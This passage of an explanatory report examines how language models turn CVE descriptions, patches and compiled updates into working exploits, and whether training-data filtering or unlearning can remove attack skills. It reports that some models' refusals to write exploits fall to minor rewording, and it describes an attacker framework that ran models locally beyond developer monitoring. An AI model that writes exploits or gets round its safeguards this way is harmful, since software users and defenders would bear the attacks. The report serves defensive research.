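| Description, patch and the full files that the patch changed | 21% | 34% |
| All the code that matters for the flaw and for reaching it | 38% | 54% |
| The same code, with guided reasoning and feedback | 68% | 72% |

The eight descriptions that were enough on their own were unusually informative. Three explained how to exploit the flaw. The other five clearly identified the cause, including the component and input involved, and the applications had no further protection against the attack.

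Missing information contributed to most of the models' failures. In 81% of GPT-4o's failures with the public material, the model didn't have all the code that determines how a visitor gets from a public page to the faulty part of the program. In 61%, it lacked some of the code needed to understand the flaw. A defender can explain and repair a flaw without knowing every route to it, but an attacker needs at least one route that works.

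The rest of the gap was a lack of ability. When GPT-4o had all the relevant code, it correctly identified the important parts about 76% of the time. In about 65% of those cases, it also worked out suitable input. In the rest, it could describe the parts of the attack but couldn't put together input that satisfied all the conditions at once. Because the researchers were analyzing failures, these figures may understate the model's general ability. This is good evidence that a model can explain an attack without being able to produce it.

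Guidance closed much of this gap, but it took considerable human skill. Zhao and colleagues extracted the relevant code by hand, divided the task into steps, supplied worked examples and told the model what went wrong when an attempt failed. The success rates of 68% and 72% therefore reflect an expert's help and don't indicate how well a beginner would do by pasting in a CVE entry.

Newer models need much less help. Tran and colleagues tested models on 190 flaws in JavaScript packages, giving them the patch and the package's code but no published report of the flaw. Software ran each proof of concept to check that it worked. With a simple method, GPT-4o mini wrote a working proof of concept for 19.5% of the flaws and Qwen3.7-Plus for 77.9%. PoCGen's more elaborate method raised GPT-4o mini's score to 48.4% but lowered Qwen3.7-Plus's to 64.2%. Qwen3.7-Plus's best result, 85.3%, came with a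 system that revised its own instructions after failures.

In one important respect, these tasks were easier than the ones Zhao and colleagues set. A proof of concept for a package can call the faulty function directly, while one for a web application has to reach it through the application's pages. The large difference between the two models on the same tasks still shows that a stronger model can succeed with much less guidance.

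Copying published exploits doesn't explain all such results. *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (2025) describes a system that starts from a CVE description, gathers related material and runs the attack in isolated test environments. The paper reports that the system reproduced some flaws that had no public proof of concept.

### Exploits that nobody ran

Running an exploit takes time, partly because somebody has to rebuild the vulnerable system first. Zhao and colleagues spent more than 600 hours on this. A faster approach is to have another model read the exploit and grade it, but a good score doesn't mean the exploit works.

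In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) took this approach, testing 17 models on 68 known flaws. They gave the models six levels of information, from the CVE description alone to a combination of official records, security advisories and material from the code-sharing site GitHub. GPT-5.2 compared each answer with a published exploit and scored it out of 26. Scores rose substantially when the models got structured technical data about the flaw, but further information made less difference.

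The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 4,500 rewritten examples of exploits. Its score rose from 6.58 to 9.38 on flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, but fell from 13.53 to 10.18 on path traversal flaws. Chen and colleagues suggest that path traversal attacks follow simple, memorized patterns, while running code remotely takes longer chains of reasoning.

The study is weak evidence that training a small model on exploits makes it a better attacker, despite the 43% improvement on remote code execution. The largest part of that gain, 0.87 points, came from avoiding destructive actions and side effects. Targeting the right flaw in the right way contributed only 0.26 points, and the trained model still scored about 1 out of 5 on that criterion. The grading also rewarded documentation and safeguards against misuse, which a real attack doesn't need.

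A model grader can also misjudge whether an exploit works. When used as graders in tests for *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), o3 rejected correct exploits and Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted nearly all exploits. When people checked the exploits, o3 was the best of the models at writing them and reproduced 13 of 27. A study with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its only grader might have reported near-perfect success.

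### Patches as explanations

A patch is often the most precise public explanation of a flaw. If the profile page's developers add a line that works out a file's final location before opening it, anyone who compares the two versions can see what the old one failed to check. Sites that haven't updated are still vulnerable.

In *Automatic patch-based exploit generation is possible* (2008), David Brumley and colleagues showed that software could generate an attack from a patch. Zhao and colleagues summarize the method as collecting the conditions that an input must meet to reach the patched code and then solving them. It worked on flaws in how programs check their input. A solver can do this without explaining the attack in words, so producing an attack doesn't require the ability to explain it, either.

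Patches also tend to come out before the CVE is published. Among 26,803 CVEs with patches on GitHub, Tran and colleagues found that developers had committed the fix first in 97.1% of cases. The median gap was 18 days and the mean was 147. During that time, attackers who watch for patches can study the flaw, while many users don't know they need to update. About 70% of the patches included no test files, so defenders often lacked a ready-made way to check whether they were affected.

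Users of commercial software usually receive only compiled updates, which are harder to read than source code. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could exploit flaws using these updates alone. The agents received the old and new compiled versions of programs with 100 known memory flaws, but no source code or description. To show that it had found a flaw, an agent had to supply an input that triggered the flaw in the old version but not in the new one. To show that it could exploit the program, it had to retrieve a secret from a running copy, and the researchers then reviewed its actions to rule out cheating.

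| Model | Triggered the flaw | Exploited the program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% |

The patch helped GPT-5.6 trigger and exploit flaws. On 20 of the tasks, it triggered 11 flaws and exploited two programs when it had only the old version. With both versions, it triggered 18 flaws and exploited five programs. The agent could use the new version to see where to look and to check that an input no longer worked after the repair.

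Sometimes the patch was useful even though it pointed to the wrong flaw. In several successful attacks, GPT-5.6 identified the flaw the patch had repaired, rejected it as too weak to be useful, and found a better one elsewhere in the old version. Accurately explaining the patched flaw wouldn't have been enough to carry out these attacks.

Attackers have started to automate the process as well. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on November 16, covers a framework called exploit_agent. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the framework continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When it identified a likely flaw, it wrote and ran an exploit without human involvement. Google's researchers found the framework on an exposed server that also held stolen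 data. The operator seemed most interested in French websites.

The stolen data suggests that the operator broke into some systems, but the server also held password-guessing tools, so it isn't clear how many victims the operator reached through the patch-based exploits. Google's researchers think attackers may find it more efficient to have language models work on patched flaws than to hunt for new ones, because patched flaws leave a limited amount of material to search. This fits the experiments, in which a patch made both finding and exploiting a flaw easier.

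### Where developers draw the line

AI companies have to decide which of these levels of detail a model may give its users. Anthropic's rules for Claude Opus 5 roughly separate explaining from attacking by allowing searches of source code but not of compiled programs. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, the safeguards also block exploit generation and penetration testing. When a request triggers the safeguards in Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 handles it instead. Approved companies and researchers can get a version of Opus 5 with looser limits.

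Drawing the line here still gives defenders the information they need for most repairs. It keeps a lot from attackers when a flaw is hard to exploit, but very little when the flaw is as simple as the one on the profile page. A proof of concept is hard to classify because it is useful to both defenders and attackers.

The restriction on compiled programs makes sense because agents can exploit flaws by comparing compiled updates. But it also hinders defenders who use commercial software and can't see its source code. Wijayadi and colleagues point out that the same skill could help them assess that software and decide which updates are most urgent.

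OpenAI's models have also refused to write exploits, though not consistently. In early tests with single prompts, Chen and colleagues found that o3 refused about 40% of requests for exploits and GPT-5 refused more than 82%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each refused fewer than 10% after minor changes to the wording. These figures are rough, and refusal rates may differ for agents. Still, refusals that minor rewording can get around won't stop many determined attackers.

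Both companies restrict what users can request, but their models are still able to attack. Wijayadi and colleagues got their exploits by running the models with safeguards off, under trusted-access programs.

### What the reader can add

The same information can be enough for one reader but not for another. On 20 of the CyberBinGym tasks, GPT-5.6 triggered 18 flaws and exploited five programs when it could reason at length. With reasoning switched off, it triggered six flaws and exploited no programs, even though it had the same files. Mistakes in using its tools caused some of the difference.

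More skilled agents also need less explanation. Wijayadi and colleagues added written descriptions of the flaws on 50 tasks where the agents already had both versions of the program. With the descriptions, Kimi K3 triggered 70% of the flaws instead of 64% and completed its only exploit. GPT-5.6 exploited 20% of the programs instead of 24%. That drop is only two programs and may be chance, but there is no sign that the descriptions gave GPT-5.6 much information it couldn't work out from the patch.

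More skill can also change what a reader thinks a flaw makes possible. All three agents caused the same kind of crash in Apache Arrow, a data-processing library. Opus 5 concluded that the flaw only allowed an attacker to read memory. GPT-5.6 found that a different input would make the program overwrite memory, and then took control of the program. Opus 5 could have explained the flaw well enough for a developer to repair it, but it would have understated the danger.

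Even GPT-5.6 was far from reliable. It had exploited 20 programs, but when the researchers rebuilt them with standard protections switched on, it still triggered 15 of the flaws and exploited only two of the programs.

A clear explanation of a simple web flaw is enough for almost any competent reader to exploit it. Exploiting a memory flaw still takes considerable skill beyond the explanation, but a language model can now supply that skill. When two flaws in PaperCut's print management software became public in 2026, security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day, according to Riley. If a company lets its model explain flaws but not exploit them, users can take the explanation to another model. The operator of exploit_agent had connected it to several models, including some hosted locally, where a developer can't monitor or block requests.

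## What a model can recognize when attack material is left out of its training

Developers could try to keep a model from learning any attack skills by leaving attack material out of its training data. This would be the most direct test of the claim that nobody can learn to recognize attacks without also learning to carry them out. Suppose a developer trained two models the same way, except that one model's training data contained no exploits. If that model recognized attacks as well as the other but couldn't carry them out, the claim would be false.

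Nobody seems to have published an experiment that leaves attack material out of a model's training and then tests whether the model can recognize an attack. Researchers have filtered biology and medicine out of training data, and they have tried to remove security knowledge from models that already had it. Their results show that filtering is good at keeping facts out of a model. It is less clear whether the model can still recognize material it never learned about, and this seems to depend on how different that material looks from the rest of the training data.

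### How data filtering works

Data filtering starts with a program that scores every training document for how likely it is to contain unwanted material. The developers remove the documents that score above a threshold and train a model from scratch on the rest. They train a second model on the unfiltered data, then test both on the unwanted subject and on abilities the filtered model should keep. A lower threshold removes more of the unwanted material but also more harmless text.

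The effect of filtering training data depends a lot on how documents are scored. In the 2025 study at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues wanted to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labeled documents, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless ones, and used these to compare six scoring methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 of 0.96, but was too expensive to run on the whole collection. A much smaller model trained for the job reached 0.94. The researchers combined the two in a two-step filter, but a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

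The small model worked better as a filter on its own. Filtering with it lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on any harmless test. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the advantage over guessing that a model trained on unfiltered data had (2.9 of 8.7 percentage points). But that model scored so close to guessing that this is weak evidence about what filtering would do to a more capable one.

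In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues got a much clearer result with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each on about 550 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms, such as "pathogen", from a list drawn from biology papers. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A looser version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents in the final stage.

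The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology when they had to assess each possible answer separately, but filtering did not reduce their performance on unrelated subjects. They also largely resisted learning the dangerous material when the researchers trained them further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The researchers chose their questions carefully because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original multiple-choice test.

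The filtered models could still use facts missing from their training if the prompt supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer after reading the summary of a particular biology paper. With the summary in the prompt, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. A defender could presumably do the same by giving a filtered security model a report on the relevant type of attack, but an attacker could give it a guide to writing exploits. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies hosting their own models could give only trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

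Both studies were about weapons-related science, and their results may not apply to cybersecurity. A model can't easily work out a laboratory finding it has never read about. Writing exploits depends much more on reasoning about programs, and a filter that removes attack material leaves nearly all of a model's programming knowledge in place. Claude Opus 5 became much better at writing exploits even though it was, according to Anthropic, "not specifically trained for cyber tasks". Filtering may therefore reduce attack ability less than it reduces knowledge of biology.

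### Recognizing a subject the model never studied

Developers face a similar problem with toxic language, because they want models that can recognize insults and threats but don't produce them. Longpre and colleagues studied this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), as did Li, Chen and colleagues in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), these studies found that training on less toxic text makes models less toxic but also worse at telling whether text is toxic. Training on less toxic text can also make it harder to teach models to refuse toxic requests. If leaving out attack material has the same effect, a model trained without it would be worse at defending against attacks.

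Rathi and Radford got a different result in their own experiments, which were on medicine. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases. Removing only the words and phrases was far more effective. At the largest size, a model trained that way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about 1/30.

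To test whether the models could still tell medical text from other text, they then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity, using labeled examples of both. The filtered models were only slightly worse than the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as models got larger.

The researchers also trained their largest models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests. The model whose training data had blanks in place of medical words refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. Another model, whose training data included the medical words but which had not learned to predict them, refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained on data with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.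 So a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject missing from its training, but how well it learns depends on how the developers removed the subject.

Rathi and Radford think the filtered models were mostly distinguishing familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That doesn't work for toxic language, because a toxic sentence can consist entirely of words the model has seen in harmless sentences. In another test that supports this explanation, the filtered models struggled to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease, both of which were unfamiliar to them.

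Many attacks are probably closer to toxic language than to medicine in this respect. A model that had never seen browser exploit code might still recognize the code as unusual. But an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and copies files uses the same commands as everyone else, so nothing in the log would be unfamiliar. Relying on unfamiliarity would also cause false alarms, as it does in anomaly detectors, because much unusual activity is harmless.

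The neurology test suggests that filtering would harm classification more than detection. A filtered model might notice that two requests were unlike normal ones but not be able to tell which was path traversal and which was a database attack. This is a guess based on small models and a different subject. The classifiers in these experiments also learned from labeled medical text, so even the good results came from systems with some exposure to the subject.

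### Removing security knowledge after training

Researchers have applied unlearning, which is extra training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, to cybersecurity. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. The cybersecurity questions, known as WMDP-Cyber, follow the stages of an attack, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of it after breaking in.

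Their unlearning method shifts a model's internal activity on text about hacking toward what it would be if someone had told the model it was a novice. To preserve the model's other abilities, the method also keeps its activity on Wikipedia articles close to what it was before.

On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, the method cut accuracy on WMDP-Cyber from 42.9% to 24.9%, about the same as guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but accuracy on its computer security questions fell sharply. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method "unlearns too much" and removes introductory security knowledge as well as dangerous knowledge. They warn that unlearning in cybersecurity may harm defenders as much as attackers, and suggest giving approved users the original model.

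This looks like evidence that attack knowledge and defense knowledge are hard to separate, but the method may have caused part of the damage. Wikipedia articles contain little about security, so they gave almost no indication of which security knowledge to keep. Li and colleagues had collected ordinary security texts for this purpose but found that unlearning worked better without them. Texts too similar to the unwanted ones could reteach the model the same material, which is a sign that the two kinds of knowledge do overlap somewhat.

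The benchmark itself mixes the two kinds of knowledge. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), researchers checked 128 of the WMDP-Cyber questions and judged that 20 of them didn't test dangerous knowledge. Their model, Gemma 2 9B, started at 58%. If unlearning removed only the dangerous knowledge, the model would guess on 108 questions and do as well as before on the other 20:

(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 0.30

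Unlearning that removes only the harmful knowledge should therefore leave a score of about 30%, or more if the harmless questions are easier than the rest. The researchers' method reached 37%, which would be the best possible score if the model could answer all the harmless questions. The same calculation for Zephyr-7B gives about 28%, so its score of 24.9% suggests that it lost some harmless knowledge too.

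Unlearning is also easy to reverse. Rathi and Radford tested a later version of Li and colleagues' method on medical knowledge. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, reversing the unlearning took about one-thirteenth as much further training as reversing the effect of their most thorough data filter. A model may still hold most of what unlearning seems to have removed, so failing a test is poor evidence that it can't carry out an attack.

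None of this work measured whether the models could find an intrusion in a log or write an exploit. Li and colleagues note that a model that scores high on their questions may still be unable to combine the knowledge into an attack. A low-scoring model may still be able to notice that a program never checks its input, since that takes little more than understanding the code.

### Leaving security papers out

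Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) came closer to the missing experiment in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* by filtering cybersecurity out before training. They trained models with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers. They treated four specialized subjects as material a developer might want to leave out. One consisted of 40 million tokens of papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems.

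Filtering out these papers is a poor substitute for filtering out exploits. Many of the papers are about defense or about how networks and operating systems work, and the web text and code left in the training data presumably included some attack material. Roland and colleagues also measured only how well the models predicted text from each subject, so their results don't show whether filtering affected the models' ability to detect or carry out attacks.

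Their most useful finding for cybersecurity comes from a test of an imperfect filter. Half of the training data had no subject labels, so the filter missed the unlabeled papers on the four subjects. The filtered model predicted text on those subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed about 85% of its training. A filter for exploits could easily miss many of them, because an exploit can look much like an ordinary program for testing software.

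Roland and colleagues also developed GRAM, an alternative to filtering that gives each sensitive subject its own small module inside the model. When the model trains on security papers, the security module always learns from them, while the rest of the model learns from them only part of the time. The developer can later switch the module off. With complete labels, GRAM worked about as well as filtering and took one training run instead of five. The researchers warn that two abilities that overlap heavily may be impossible to separate by any method.

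Another recent method makes filtering harder to undo. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, mention cyber misuse as a reason for their work but tested the method on medicine. They removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them in one step after every 50 ordinary training steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text. Bringing a model of about one billion parameters up to the level of an unfiltered one then took 2.09 million tokens of medical papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

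Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model had trained on. The difference from the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment is probably mostly due to what each study measured. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well theirs predicted medical papers. A model can presumably get better at predicting such papers partly by learning how they are written. Roland and colleagues' results also depend on predicting text, which is another reason to be cautious about them.

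### Claude Opus 4.7

At least one company has tried to weaken the attack skills of a model it sells. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that it had experimented during training with ways to selectively reduce the model's cyber skills, but the announcement didn't describe a method or report a measured effect. Bathgate, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, couldn't remember another developer deliberately weakening one of its leading models.

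In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz describes the model's cyber skills as similar to those of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 was notably better at software engineering, so its efforts to limit the model's cyber skills may have held them back. But skills don't all improve at the same rate, so those efforts may also have had no effect.

Opus 4.7 scored low on ExploitGym and placed first in SecRespond, which fits the idea that it was a better defender than attacker. But it often stopped working on exploits early, and it was one of the models that graded the SecRespond reports. No public version of Opus 4.7 was trained without Anthropic's efforts, so we can't tell what those efforts changed.

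### The missing experiment

A proper test would need at least four models that differed only in their training data.

| Model | Working exploits | Descriptions of attacks | Ordinary code and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| No exploits | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| No attack material | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| Control | Kept | Kept | Some removed |

The control is necessary because a model also learns from exploits how memory and operating systems work. If the model trained without exploits were worse at judging code, the reason might only be that it had learned less about those subjects. For the control, the researchers would remove a similar amount of ordinary code on the same topics. They would replace whatever they removed with unrelated text, so that all four models trained on equal amounts.

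For simple flaws, exploits will be hard to separate from descriptions. MITRE's description of path traversal includes a working request, so a filter can hardly remove the exploit and keep the description. A description of a memory flaw in a browser is very different from an exploit for it. The experiment should include both kinds of flaw, but the memory flaws would be more informative.

The filter would also have to catch short passages inside otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. Developers would have to remove any tests included with repaired programs that trigger the old flaws, as well as any exploits in the examples they later use to train the model to follow instructions.

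Model size is the biggest practical obstacle. If the unfiltered model can't write exploits, the experiment can't show whether filtering removes that ability. Even Opus 4.6 almost always failed to exploit Firefox, so a full version of the test may need several training runs that only a leading company could afford. A cheaper version would train one model without attack material, then continue training separate copies on descriptions, on exploits or on more ordinary code. Roland and colleagues found that a similar approach worked about as well as filtering, though only in much smaller models. GRAM could also help, with one module for exploits and another for descriptions.

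To test detection, the researchers would give each model logs of almost entirely harmless activity, with some attacks from after its training data ends, and compare recall at the same low false positive rate. To test classification, they would have each model sort attacks into categories, first with only the category names and then with definitions, because a filtered model might be able to tell the attacks apart without knowing their names.

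To test how well the models judge code, the researchers would give them vulnerable programs and repaired versions of the same programs. The models would have to identify the flaw or answer that there was none. They shouldn't have to supply an input that triggers the flaw, because that would test part of the ability to attack. To test explanation, the researchers would have each model write a repair based on its own account of the flaw, then check the repair against variants of the attack that were new to the model.

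The test of attack ability would use isolated copies of real software and go in stages, from triggering a flaw to taking control of the program. The models would try this with and without a full description of the flaw, since a model that fails without one may only have failed to find the flaw. None of the models should have been trained to refuse such tasks. The researchers should also allow many attempts and check whether a little extra training on exploits restores the ability.

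Finally, they would repeat the recognition tests with a prompt that includes a report on the relevant type of attack. If a filtered model did badly without the report but well with it, the model would have lacked facts that a defender can supply, rather than the ability to use them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unfiltered model identifies 80% of the flaws in a set of programs and can exploit 30%, while the model trained without exploits identifies 78% and can exploit 28%. The exploits in the training data would have made little difference to either skill. Because the filtered model could still attack, filtering would be nearly useless as a safeguard, and the claim about learning would remain untested.

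If the model trained without any attack material named 50% of the flaws and exploited 2%, the result would fit the claim that the two skills are learned together. But it would also fit the simpler explanation that recognizing flaws takes some exposure to attacks. If the model whose training data kept the descriptions named 78% and still exploited only 2%, the descriptions would have taught it to recognize flaws without teaching it to exploit them, and the claim would be false for judging code. The claim might still be true for another of the four tasks, so the experiment has to test each one.
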